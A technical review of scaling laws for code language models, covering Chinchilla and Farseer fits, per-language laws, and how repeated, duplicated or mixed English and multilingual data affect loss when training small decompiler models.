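The average error on the 117 losses was 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer. Farseer has more adjustable constants, so a somewhat closer fit is to be expected. In the Farseer fit, the data exponent b(N) falls from 0.35 for the smallest model to 0.19 for the largest.

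Neither formula is suitable for planning a small decompiler, because the smallest token budget in the grid is six times the 319.5 million source tokens in the large C set, and the formulas have no term for repeated passes over the data.

### The Chinchilla fit at three test points

To test the formulas beyond the grid, Luo and colleagues trained three more models with the same reported compute budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The first had 20 training tokens per parameter, the popular rule for English. The second had 150, the best ratio according to the Farseer fit, and the third had 424, an extreme case.

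The fitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 0.2193 + 534.374 / N^0.4853 + 76.0743 / D^0.2983, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For 6.37 billion parameters and 127 billion tokens, the size term is 0.0093 and the data term is 0.0371, so the predicted loss is 0.2657. Doubling the parameters multiplies the size term by 0.714 and lowers the predicted loss by 0.0027. Doubling the tokens multiplies the data term by 0.813 and lowers the predicted loss by 0.0069. The table gives the same calculations for the other two models.

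| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Gain from doubling the data | Gain from doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.0093 | 0.0371 | 0.2657 | 0.0069 | 0.0027 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.0154 | 0.0276 | 0.2623 | 0.0052 | 0.0044 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.0199 | 0.0237 | 0.2629 | 0.0044 | 0.0057 |

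At 20 tokens per parameter the model is data-limited, and doubling its data lowers the predicted loss more than twice as much as doubling its size. At 424 tokens per parameter, doubling its size helps more. The two gains are close at 150, and under the balance condition the formula's best ratio for this budget is about 190. The choice between 150 and 190 hardly matters, because the predicted losses differ by less than 0.0001.

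About 84% of each predicted loss is the constant 0.2193, which does not depend on N or D. The division of the budget between N and D affects only the remaining 0.04 or so.

The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on the compute budget. With these exponents, the best N grows as C^0.38 and the best D as C^0.62, so a tenfold larger budget raises the best ratio about 1.7-fold. At a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, the formula's best ratio is only about 40. Hoffmann and colleagues also measured GitHub code, but their exponents, 0.53 for N and 0.47 for D, would make the best ratio fall slightly as budgets grow.

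### What the test models scored

| Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Chinchilla prediction | Error | Farseer prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 3.5% | 0.2593 | 0.9% |
| 150 | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 3.4% | 0.2535 | 0.1% |
| 424 | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 1.7% | 0.2558 | 1.0% |

(Luo and colleagues' table gives the errors in parts per thousand. Their text quotes the best Farseer result as an error of 1.17%, but it is 0.12%.)

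The model with 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss, 1.2% below the model with 20 and 1.8% below the one with 424. The three models gave the correct token an average probability of 77.6%, 77.4% and 77.2%, respectively. These differences in loss are close to the formulas' average error on the runs they were fitted to. Each point is also a single run, so there is no estimate of how much the loss varies between repeated runs. Kaplan and colleagues saw repeated runs differ by about 0.02, though on English text with much higher losses.

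Both formulas also ranked the two worse models in the wrong order, predicting a lower loss for the model with 424 tokens per parameter than for the model with 20. The Chinchilla fit predicted that loss would rise by 0.0006 between 150 and 424 tokens per parameter, about an eighth of the measured 0.0048. Only three of the 117 fitted runs had more than 424 tokens per parameter, all with models under 300 million parameters, so the fits had little data at such high ratios. This is a reason to doubt the upper end of any recommended range, including the claim that the best ratio keeps rising with the budget.

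The English rule of 20 tokens per parameter was probably not the best choice for code at this compute budget, but following it raised the loss only slightly. Other considerations may therefore decide the choice of model size. The 2.27-billion-parameter model has a slightly lower loss than the 6.37-billion one and takes roughly a third as much computation per token to run, but it needs 2.7 times as much training code, so a team with only 127 billion tokens can't train it this way.

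### Why code might need more data

Luo and colleagues attribute the high ratio to the repetitiveness of code. A model learns the common syntax, templates and idioms early in training and then gains little from most new tokens. They suggest improving the data, for instance by giving complex code more weight, because adding more of the same is expensive.

Increasing model size, however, helps more on code than on English in their comparison. They suggest that a larger model can better learn how simple constructs combine into complex algorithms. They had expected code models to stop improving with size sooner than English ones, since most well-known code models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. They now think those models are small because good code is scarce and because completing code as a programmer types requires a fast model.

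The fitted constants partly support this account. At a billion parameters, the data exponent in the Farseer fit is about 0.26 for code, compared with 0.31 in Li and colleagues' sweep on a mix of web text, mathematics and code, so additional data lowers the loss a little more slowly on code. The Chinchilla fits suggest a second cause. Their data exponents are almost the same, 0.30 for code and 0.28 for Hoffmann and colleagues' English text, but the size exponent is 0.49 for code and 0.34 for English. The size term therefore shrinks faster on code as the model grows, so a fairly small model is enough and the remaining compute is better used on more tokens. This may be part of the reason code models need more tokens per parameter.

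Luo and colleagues did not test the repetition explanation directly, which would require sweeps on corpora with different amounts of repetition. The held-out code is another possible cause. Models trained on public GitHub code and tested on a company's internal code may benefit from a wider range of examples, which could raise the best ratio even if it is not higher for code in general.

### Whether any of the loss is irreducible

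The two fits agree on the 117 measured losses to within about 1% but imply different limits for unlimited scaling. The Chinchilla fit has a floor of 0.2193, so even a perfect model would give the correct token a probability of only about 80%. The Farseer fit has a limit of 8 × 10⁻⁷, effectively zero, which would mean near-certain predictions.

The Chinchilla and Farseer formulas already disagree at ordinary sizes. For the model with 2.27 billion parameters and 341 billion tokens, the Chinchilla formula estimates that more data could remove 0.028 of the loss but not the other 0.235. The Farseer estimates are about 0.056 and 0.196. Farseer therefore predicts about twice as much benefit from collecting more code, although both formulas describe the existing runs well.

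The test results somewhat favour Farseer. The Chinchilla prediction was too high at all three points, as would happen if its floor were too high. But Farseer's better predictions don't establish that the floor is zero, since Videau and colleagues' law also lets size and data interact but keeps an irreducible loss. All of the measured losses are above 0.25, well over either floor, so they can't show whether the floor is zero.

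Luo and colleagues also argue from theory that a limit near zero is plausible. When a model predicts a token from the 4,095 before it, so many preceding sequences are possible that almost every one in a finite corpus occurs only once. Within that corpus, only one token follows each of these sequences, so the corpus contains almost no uncertainty for a model that reads long stretches of text.

This argument works for the training corpus but not for held-out code. A model can lower its training loss by memorising what follows a sequence that occurs only once, but this does not help it predict a new file. There, several continuations are possible however unusual the preceding text is, because the programmer could have chosen another name or order of statements. Validation loss could reach zero only on code in which programmers had no such choices. Luo and colleagues accept that loss might have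 a positive floor for an idealised, endless source of code, and loss on new code is closer to that case.

Fitted floors are fragile for other reasons too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six English-language models with and without an irreducible term. Leaving the term out changed the size exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the fit's squared error almost ten times as large. A straight line on a log-log plot is therefore weak evidence that the floor is zero, since the true curve should bend. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters in every model's count moved the fitted floor of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs between 1.57 and 1.90. It also made the best ratio of tokens to parameters vary more with the compute budget.

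Whether embeddings count as parameters could affect the scaling-law fit for code. A vocabulary of 100,000 entries would add about 100 million parameters to the smallest of the 117 models, an increase of about 50%, but would increase the largest by only 8%.

### Seven languages fitted separately

The closest thing to an independent check on code is a sweep by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*. They trained 420 models from scratch, 60 for each of seven programming languages. The ten sizes run from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and the six budgets from 2 to 64 billion tokens. For each language they fitted a law of the Chinchilla form, with these results:

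| Language | Size exponent | Data exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.321 | 1.350 | 0.288 |
| Java | 0.447 | 1.129 | 0.397 |
| Rust | 0.643 | 1.297 | 0.397 |
| Go | 0.845 | 1.149 | 0.414 |
| TypeScript | 0.439 | 1.303 | 0.518 |
| JavaScript | 0.692 | 1.247 | 0.554 |
| Python | 0.221 | 1.217 | 0.566 |

Irreducible loss is lowest for languages in which the programmer has to declare types, such as C# and Java, and highest for Python and JavaScript, which determine types when the program runs. Python's irreducible loss of 0.566 corresponds to a probability of about 57% for the correct token, compared with 67% for Rust.

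Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between Python and Rust to how much freedom each language gives programmers. Python programmers can write the same thing in many styles and rarely declare variable types. Rust requires explicit types in many places and has a rigid syntax and strict rules on memory use, so the code already written narrows down what can come next. They argue that models can therefore learn Rust with fewer parameters and less data.

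Types can be only part of the reason. TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with optional type annotations, and its floor is only 0.036 below JavaScript's, whereas C#'s is 0.23 below TypeScript's. Brackets, keywords and repeated type names are also easy to predict, so a language that uses many of them has a lower average loss per token even if the logic of its programs is just as hard to predict. The training data may contribute too, since the other languages' code consists of counterparts to the Python programs. If those counterparts were translations, they may be more uniform than code written in those languages from the start.

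The exponents are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues' text contradicts their own fitted values. They write that Python has the highest exponents for both model size and data, that Rust's are notably smaller, and that interpreted languages gain more from scale than compiled ones. In the fitted values, Python has the lowest size exponent of the seven languages, and its data exponent is below Rust's. The average exponents for interpreted and compiled languages show no clear difference in the claimed direction. Yang and colleagues also describe Rust as saturating early, which does agree with the fitted values, since a high exponent makes the corresponding term vanish quickly.

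In a later experiment from the same paper, models trained for two passes over 64 billion tokens of a single language reached a loss of about 0.53 on JavaScript and 0.38 on Rust, below the fitted irreducible losses of 0.554 and 0.397. If the validation code was the same, the fits overestimated the irreducible loss for these two languages.

Yang and colleagues tested their scaling laws by dividing 350 billion code tokens among seven languages, once equally and once as the laws recommended, and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each mixture. The recommended mixture gave Python about 27 billion more tokens than the equal one. The share of programming problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over five languages, was 21.3% with the recommended mixture and 19.8% with the equal one. Python rose from 23.2% to 29.9%, while JavaScript and C# each fell by 1.2 points. This is some evidence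 that an equal division is not the best one. But almost any law would predict that Python improves with about 50% more tokens, so the result does little to confirm the fitted exponents.

### Does data help more than size?

Yang and colleagues state that for code in every language, more data brings greater gains than a larger model. Luo and colleagues emphasise how well code models respond to size, finding that a larger model gains more on code than on English and that a given improvement from data alone takes more tokens on code. The two findings are compatible because Luo and colleagues compare code with English, not data with model size.

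Luo and colleagues' Chinchilla fit mostly supports Yang and colleagues' claim. It predicts a larger gain from doubling the data than from doubling the model size in 51 of the 60 combinations of model size and token budget that Yang and colleagues used. The exceptions are models of up to 0.4 billion parameters that already have plenty of tokens. The grid stops at 64 billion tokens, so nearly all models above half a billion parameters are data-limited, and doubling the data should help them more.

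The studies disagree about how quickly the gains from more data shrink. With Luo and colleagues' data exponent of 0.30, going from 2 to 64 billion tokens divides the data term by 2.8. With the 1.22 that Yang and colleagues found for Python, it divides the term by 68, after which more Python code would reduce the loss very little. Under the balance condition from the Chinchilla formula, the best number of tokens D is proportional to N^(a/b), where N is the model size and a and b are the size and data exponents. For Python a/b is 0.18, so a model ten times as large would need only about 1.5 times as many tokens. Yang and colleagues instead conclude that a high data exponent relative to the size exponent favours larger training sets. That can be true at small budgets, where the data term is still large, but at large budgets their formula implies that most of any extra computation should go into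 a larger model.

The steep exponents probably come from the weakest runs. In Yang and colleagues' plots, the loss at the smallest budgets reaches roughly 2 for Python and higher still for Java. For the weakest setting in Luo and colleagues' grid, the formula gives about 0.4. Differences in tokenizer and test code are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. More likely, many of Yang and colleagues' models had barely begun to learn after 2 billion tokens, so their loss fell steeply as the budget grew. Luo and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each run, while Yang and colleagues describe no such step. If so, the exponents of 1.1 to 1.35 describe early training and would mislead anyone who used them to plan a larger run.

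### The best model size judged by tasks

All of these laws use the loss on ordinary files of code. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best model size changes when the loss is measured on specific tasks instead. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. About 58% of the training text was rich in factual knowledge and 20% contained code. They computed the loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of test questions, which included trivia questions and programming benchmarks such as HumanEval. For the programming benchmarks, this loss measures how well a model predicts a given correct solution, not how often the model's own solutions pass the tests.

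The Chinchilla formula fitted these results poorly, probably because the test sets are small and noisy. Roberts and colleagues instead fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best model size. On code tasks, the best models were smaller and trained on more tokens than a published law fitted to general validation loss recommends for the same budgets, while on knowledge questions they were larger than it recommends. Roberts and colleagues hypothesized this difference from one group of test sets and confirmed it on another, so it is less likely to be noise.

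This result agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding, though it rests on a different kind of evidence and depends partly on the data mixture. At the smallest budget, the best model size for code tasks rose steadily as Roberts and colleagues increased the share of code in the training data from 11% to more than 80%. When only a fifth of the tokens are code, a model must read a lot of other text to see enough code, which by itself favours small models and long training. Scarcity does not explain the whole difference, because knowledge questions still called for larger models than code did when each had the same share of the data. Roberts and colleagues suspect that a model can compress code into reusable patterns but must store facts individually. They also found that benchmarks covering several programming languages favoured larger models than Python-only benchmarks did, perhaps because the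 rarer languages are harder to compress at these sizes, but they could not test this on their held-out benchmarks.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that parabola fits of this kind are systematically biased. It describes the likely errors in published studies but does not quantify them. The criticism also applies to Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate for GitHub code, which used the same method, but not to Luo and colleagues' fits. A bias would affect code and knowledge tasks alike, so it casts more doubt on the exact sizes than on the difference between the two skills.

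The results of the code sweeps may depend on the choice of validation set. Roberts and colleagues repeated their analysis with three general validation sets, two of web text and one of code. At the smallest budget, the choice of set changed the estimated best parameter count by more than 30%, and by almost 50% for some training mixtures. At the three largest budgets, it still changed the estimate by more than 10%. Luo and colleagues' ratio of 150 is based on a single validation set from one company, so using a different set could change it by a similar amount.

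A moderate error in model size may raise the loss only slightly. Under Luo and colleagues' Chinchilla fit, a model 30% smaller or 50% larger than the best one at their test budget has a loss only about 0.0005 (0.2%) higher. But the fit underestimated the increase in loss at 424 tokens per parameter about eightfold, so the actual increase could be closer to 1 or 2%.

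## What repeated, duplicated and borrowed data are worth

Public code runs out sooner than the size of GitHub suggests. Luo and colleagues had 895 billion tokens of filtered public code. At their best ratio of 150 tokens per parameter, one pass over all of it would be enough to train a model of only about 6 billion parameters. That estimate is too high, because the best ratio rises with the compute budget. By the balance condition in their Chinchilla fit, the best model for one pass over this data has about 3.4 billion parameters.

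A single language has far less data. Python makes up a little over 8% of the pool, or roughly 75 billion tokens. At 150 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with half a billion parameters. At the same ratio, the 319.5 million source tokens in the large C decompilation set would be enough for a model with about 2 million.

These figures describe the best use of a fixed compute budget. They are not a minimum, and a larger model trained on the same code may still do better. A team with spare computing power but no more code can train on the same code several times, keep duplicates that it would otherwise remove, or add other data, such as English text or code in another programming language.

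### Several passes over the same text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 400 decoder-only models on English web text for up to 1,500 passes over the data. To predict the loss, it replaced data size in the Chinchilla formula with effective data, the amount of new text that would lower the loss as much as the repeated text did.

They assume that each further pass is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. If D counts each token once and R is the number of passes after the first, the effective data is

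$$D_{\text{eff}}=D\left[1+(1-\delta)+(1-\delta)^2+\dots+(1-\delta)^R\right].$$

Summing the series, and writing R* for (1 − δ)/δ, gives a close approximation when δ is small:

$$D_{\text{eff}}\approx D\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

When R is much smaller than R*, the effective data is nearly D(1 + R), so repeated text is worth almost as much as new text. As R grows, the effective data levels off at D(1 + R*). Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to 182 runs and found R* = 15.4, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.06. By this formula, a data set repeated any number of times is worth at most as much as new text 16.4 times its size.

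The table applies this constant to the large C set.

| Passes | Source tokens processed | Effective data | Value relative to new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 billion | 0.32 billion | 100% |
| 2 | 0.64 billion | 0.63 billion | 98% |
| 4 | 1.28 billion | 1.19 billion | 93% |
| 8 | 2.56 billion | 2.12 billion | 83% |
| 16 | 5.11 billion | 3.38 billion | 66% |
| 64 | 20.4 billion | 5.16 billion | 25% |

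The fourth pass over the same code adds about 85% as much as a pass over new code would, and the sixteenth adds about 39%. The effect on the loss is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the data term shrinks slowly as data grows. With the fitted exponent of 0.353, the data term after four passes is only 2.5% larger than after one pass over four times as much code.

Training on the same data a few times gives nearly the same loss on held-out data as training on new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. With 44 passes over 4 billion tokens, the loss began to rise partway through training. A smaller model, with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged 20.9 on 19 English tasks after one pass, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after 14 and 14.1 after 44, on a scale where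 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Training loss was lowest for the models with the fewest distinct tokens, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that four passes are almost as good as new data, that useful gains continue to about 16, and that by 40 a further pass has no benefit.

Those limits apply to models whose size suits a single pass. In another set of runs, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the data at 100 million tokens, a size between those of the large OCaml and C sets, and varied both model size and the number of passes. The best model for one pass had about 7 million parameters and a loss of 8.10. The lowest loss, 3.72, needed roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes. With so little data, a model trained for one pass misses most of what it could learn. Adding passes or parameters beyond those that gave the lowest loss raised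 it again, and several models showed double descent, with a loss that rose at around 200 passes and later fell.

A brief rise in validation loss is a poor reason to stop training. The developers of Galactica, a model trained on scientific text, ended its training early because validation loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth pass through the data. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of new passes, after which the loss continued to fall.

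None of these runs repeated code, but Muennighoff and colleagues report that the developers of the later StarCoder2 code models successfully repeated data at the scale of trillions of tokens, based on these results.

### When another pass does harm

Effective data can level off but never shrink, so the formula cannot predict a loss that rises with further passes. Lovelace and colleagues treat repeated tokens as new and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, their formula is

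$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^a}+\frac{B}{\left[D(1+R)\right]^b}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{D}.$$

The penalty grows with every repeat and with the number of parameters per token, so doubling the model's size increases the penalty as much as halving the data. Lovelace and colleagues found P to be about 0.023 nats on English web text. On the 81 of their runs that repeated data, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, while the effective-data formula explained 58%. It also explained more of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, 94% against 84 to 87%.

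The best number of passes is where the gain from one more equals the penalty it adds. Setting the slope with respect to R to zero gives

$$\frac{b\,B}{D^b(1+R)^{1+b}}=P\,\frac{N}{D}.$$

With the English constants, the best number of passes over the large C set is about 12 for the 187-million-parameter decompiler and about 27 for the 62-million-parameter one. Lovelace and colleagues tested at most 16. For the small C set, which had 48 parameters per source token, a single repeat would add 1.1 nats. This is a large extrapolation, because the repeated runs used to fit P had at most about five parameters per distinct token. Still, the result is consistent with the early overfitting that Hosseini and Dolan-Gavitt saw.

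The two formulas lead to opposite advice on model size. Muennighoff and colleagues found that parameters beyond the single-pass optimum lose value faster than repeated tokens do, so they recommend a smaller model and more passes. In their test with 25 billion distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, a model with 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 passes reached a loss of 2.359, slightly better than 2.376 for a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 passes.

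Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer passes. They trained the model that each formula picked for the same data and computation, and compared perplexity on held-out text:

| Distinct tokens | Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| 250 million | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
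| 250 million | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 500 million | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 500 million | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The best model in the table has more than four parameters per distinct token.

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues took the Chinchilla constants from other researchers' runs, but those constants fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs poorly, and the term for excess parameters compensated for the error. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the baseline, the constant that limits the value of excess parameters rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which effectively removed the limit and reversed the advice.

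This reanalysis is convincing about the formula, but the smaller model still did 0.7% better in one pair of runs at 25 billion tokens. The trials with 250 and 500 million tokens are much closer in size to the large C set, so for a decompiler the advice to use a larger model and fewer passes is better supported.

Regularisation also changes how many passes over the data a model can benefit from. With weight decay ten times the usual strength, the penalty constant P fell by about 70%. The stronger weight decay raised the loss after a single pass, so it helped only when there was enough computation to repeat the data several times. At 250 million tokens and the most computation tested, the best model with ordinary weight decay had 3 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 23.13 after two passes. The best model with strong weight decay had 1 billion parameters and reached 20.34 after six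 passes.

The training task may matter as much. Lin and Xie's gap-filling code model was still improving after about 80 passes over its training data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text, resist overfitting on repeated data much better than models that predict the next token.

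### A small part repeated many times

Developers often repeat only part of their data, for instance to give good code more weight. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when most of the training text is new and a small subset is repeated many times.

In their main runs, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them unique and 10% repeats of a much smaller sample. Repeating the sample a few times or a very large number of times did little damage, but numbers in between were harmful. When 0.1% of the data recurred 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one less than half its size. The damage peaked at about the point where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, so tracking that loss separately can give a warning.

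Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with a calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats on ordinary text, and a model half its size about 2.2. If the larger model spends half its capacity on memorising the repeated tenth of its data, its loss falls to zero on that tenth and rises to 2.2 on the rest. Its average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0, so memorising lowers the training loss even though the model gets worse on everything else. Memorising a tiny sample takes little capacity, and the model cannot memorise a large sample that recurs only a few times, so the harm is greatest between these extremes.

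Larger models reach the harmful range after fewer repeats. With 122 repeats, performance suffered only in models above about 100 million parameters. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters, roughly the size of the smaller decompilers, performed like models 55% of their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 80% of its size.

Average loss understates some of the harm from repeated training data. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the same paragraph 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, a model's loss on ordinary text matched that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller, but its copying ability matched that of a model up to three times smaller. This could hurt models of code, which constantly have to copy names from earlier lines, though the researchers measured copying only on English prose.

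Hernandez and colleagues also trained models on Python, with half the tokens coming from a repeated subset. Again, a middle range of repetition was harmful and the range depended on model size, but the pattern was noisier and had a somewhat different shape. One reason may be that they ran fewer Python experiments. The Python corpus also had only 45 billion tokens, so the models went through it about 2.2 times and even the "unique" half contained repeats. The researchers add that Python code may contain more accidental repetition than prose, because programmers paste examples and copy whole projects.

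The damage from repeated data carried over to fine-tuning. An 800-million-parameter model was trained on English with half its tokens repeated at the most harmful frequency, then fine-tuned on unique Python code. It did worse than a model trained on the same Python code from scratch, by the equivalent of a 1.6-fold cut in parameters.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) criticises how Hernandez and colleagues measured the damage. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, which left the large ones undertrained and the small ones overtrained, so "half its size" may not hold for models trained on suitable amounts of data. The criticism casts more doubt on the size of the damage than on the existence of a harmful range.

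### Copied functions in the training set

Code collections contain a similar mixture by accident, since a popular library file may appear in hundreds of projects while most files appear once. Suppose a set of 2 million functions contains 1 million that occur once and 10,000 that occur 100 times each, which makes 1.01 million distinct functions. By the effective-data formula, 100 copies of one function are worth about 16 distinct functions, so one pass over the set is worth about 1.16 million. The larger C decompiler would then have about one useful token per parameter, compared with 1.7 by a plain count. After five passes, it would have trained on each copied function 500 times.

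Even this estimate is optimistic, because it counts surplus copies as useless when they are harmful. Memorising a function that occurs 100 times takes no more storage than memorising one that occurs once, but it lowers the average loss 100 times as much, which is the same gain as memorising a single function in a set of 20,000. Copies therefore weaken the main benefit of a large training set, which is that memorising any one function lowers the average loss less as more functions are added.

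If the validation set contains some of the same functions as the training set, the copies also hide the overfitting. The table shows this for the two shares of copied test files that Allamanis measured in Java code, which were 24.1%, and 8.9% when each project was kept on one side of the split. The losses, for an earlier and a later point in training, are invented.

| Point in training | Loss on new functions | Loss on copied functions | Measured loss, 24.1% copies | Measured loss, 8.9% copies |
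|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.476 | 0.491 |
| Later | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.442 | 0.510 |

As the model memorises its training data, it gets worse on new functions. If 24.1% of the validation functions are copies of training functions, the validation loss still falls, so early stopping would keep the later, worse model. If 8.9% are copies, the loss rises, as it should. Copies also distort comparisons of model size, because a larger model can memorise more of them. In practice, accuracy can differ widely between copied and new functions, as it did for DIRTY's type predictions.

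The remedy is to remove copies before splitting the data, and to keep all the code from one project on the same side of the split. The effect of removing copies on model quality seems to depend on how noisy the data is. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this effect on two English web collections, C4 and the noisier OSCAR. They deleted every document that shared a run of at least 100 characters with another, then repeated the rest until each model had processed the same number of tokens as before. The table gives average scores on the 19 English tasks.

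| Collection | Parameters | Original | Deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.8 billion | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| C4 | 4.2 billion | 22.2 | 20.5 |
| OSCAR | 2.8 billion | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| OSCAR | 4.2 billion | 21.4 | 22.8 |

Deduplication helped on OSCAR and appeared to hurt on C4. But two of the 19 tasks account for nearly all of the C4 drop, and scores on both varied widely between runs, so the drop is weak evidence against deduplication. The deduplication rule was also so strict that it left only 21 billion tokens of C4, which the larger model had to train on four times.

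In a smaller test, models trained on deduplicated text had a higher loss on ordinary C4 validation text than models trained on the original text. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute a similar result in their larger models to the validation set, which still contained common passages that the models trained without deduplication had probably memorised. If so, the higher loss doesn't show that deduplication made the models worse.

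Raw GitHub code is probably closer to OSCAR than to C4, since about 70% of its files are clones. Deduplication is therefore more likely to help, but a rule of 100 shared characters would be far too strict for source files, because a standard licence notice is longer than that. Rules that compare whole files miss a function pasted into two otherwise different files. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* notes that heavily deduplicated web collections also keep near-copies and reworded templates. Luo and colleagues' pool of 895 billion tokens, though already deduplicated, may therefore contain fewer distinct functions than expected for its size.

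### Adding English

English text is far more plentiful than good code, and developers often train code models on a mixture of the two. Luo and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their whole sweep on two mixtures. They trained 117 models on 70% code and 30% English, and another 117 on 30% code and 70% English. They then fitted a Farseer law to each sweep and compared the predicted losses on the same held-out code.

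Mixing English into the training data helped only small models that had little code. For a model with 31.6 million parameters, both mixtures, one with 70% code and one with 30%, gave a lower loss than pure code when there were fewer than about 40 code tokens per parameter. The 70% mixture kept its advantage up to nearly 300, while the 30% mixture was the best of the three only below 5. At 173 million parameters, the mixtures had almost no advantage, and at 940 million, pure code was better at every ratio. At 336 tokens per parameter, pure code was best for models of every size and the 30% mixture was worst.

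Luo and colleagues suggest that a small code set does not give a model enough to learn from, and that adding English text helps by supplying general knowledge and reducing memorisation. A larger model with enough code benefits less from the English, which also shifts it away from the text it has to predict.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the benefit for small models. The smallest model that Luo and colleagues trained had 201 million parameters, so the curve for 31.6 million is extrapolated from their fitted formulas. The comparison also counts only code tokens. At the same number of code tokens, a model trained on 70% code processes 1.4 times as many tokens in total as one trained only on code, and a model trained on 30% code processes 3.3 times as many. This extra training could explain part of the gain for small models. The harm to large models is more convincing because it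 appeared even though they had also trained for longer.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested the reverse, adding Python to English. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced between 10% and 90% of the English with Python from The Stack. The average score on English tasks was 22.1 without Python, 23.8 with half the tokens in Python and 19.3 with 90%. Most of the rise came from bAbI, a test of tracking people and objects in short stories, where the score went from 0 to 23.2. Without bAbI, the average was 23.4 with no Python and 23.8 with half.

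From this they conclude that code can double the data available to an English model. The experiment doesn't show that English can do the same for a code model, since none of the 19 tasks involve programming. The model trained on the most Python had the lowest Python validation loss, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' results for large models.

The findings above concern models that write code. Models that describe code have to write English, and pretraining CodeTrans mostly on English sentences raised its documentation scores considerably.

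### A second programming language or a second pass

Code in another programming language is closer to the target language than English is. Yang and colleagues compared adding such code with repeating code in the target language. For each of seven languages, they trained one model on two passes over 64 billion tokens of that language. They also trained a model on each pair of languages, with 64 billion tokens of each, so every model processed 128 billion tokens. For each language, they compared the validation loss of the paired models with that of the model trained on repeated data.

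Their report of the results contains two errors, both of which remain in the version published at ACL 2026. One is in the equation for the gain, which subtracts the loss of the repeated run from the loss of the paired run. This makes a positive gain a higher loss, but the text calls a positive gain an improvement. The preprint reports a loss of 0.718 for Java trained with C# and 0.903 for Java repeated, and describes this as a 20.5% improvement, so a gain means a lower loss.

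The main table also lists the losses under the wrong languages. The percentages are in the right columns, but the losses are in the order Python, TypeScript, Rust, Java, Go, JavaScript, C#. When the losses are moved to the right columns, they all agree with their percentages. The table below gives the corrected values, with the change in loss relative to a second pass in brackets.

| Target language | Loss after a second pass | Most helpful partner | Least helpful partner |
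|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.753 | Java, 0.743 (−1.4%) | Rust, 0.773 (+2.7%) |
| Java | 0.903 | C#, 0.718 (−20.6%) | Python, 0.849 (−6.0%) |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | Python, 0.513 (−5.5%) | Go, 0.535 (−1.3%) |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | Python, 0.512 (−4.2%) | Rust, 0.528 (−1.2%) |
| C# | 0.346 | Python, 0.333 (−3.8%) | Go, 0.340 (−1.9%) |
| Go | 0.433 | Python, 0.412 (−4.8%) | JavaScript, 0.421 (−2.7%) |
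| Rust | 0.395 | JavaScript, 0.379 (−4.2%) | Go, 0.384 (−2.8%) |

(The corrected two-pass losses for JavaScript and Rust, 0.542 and 0.395, are still just below the irreducible losses that Yang and colleagues fitted for those languages.)

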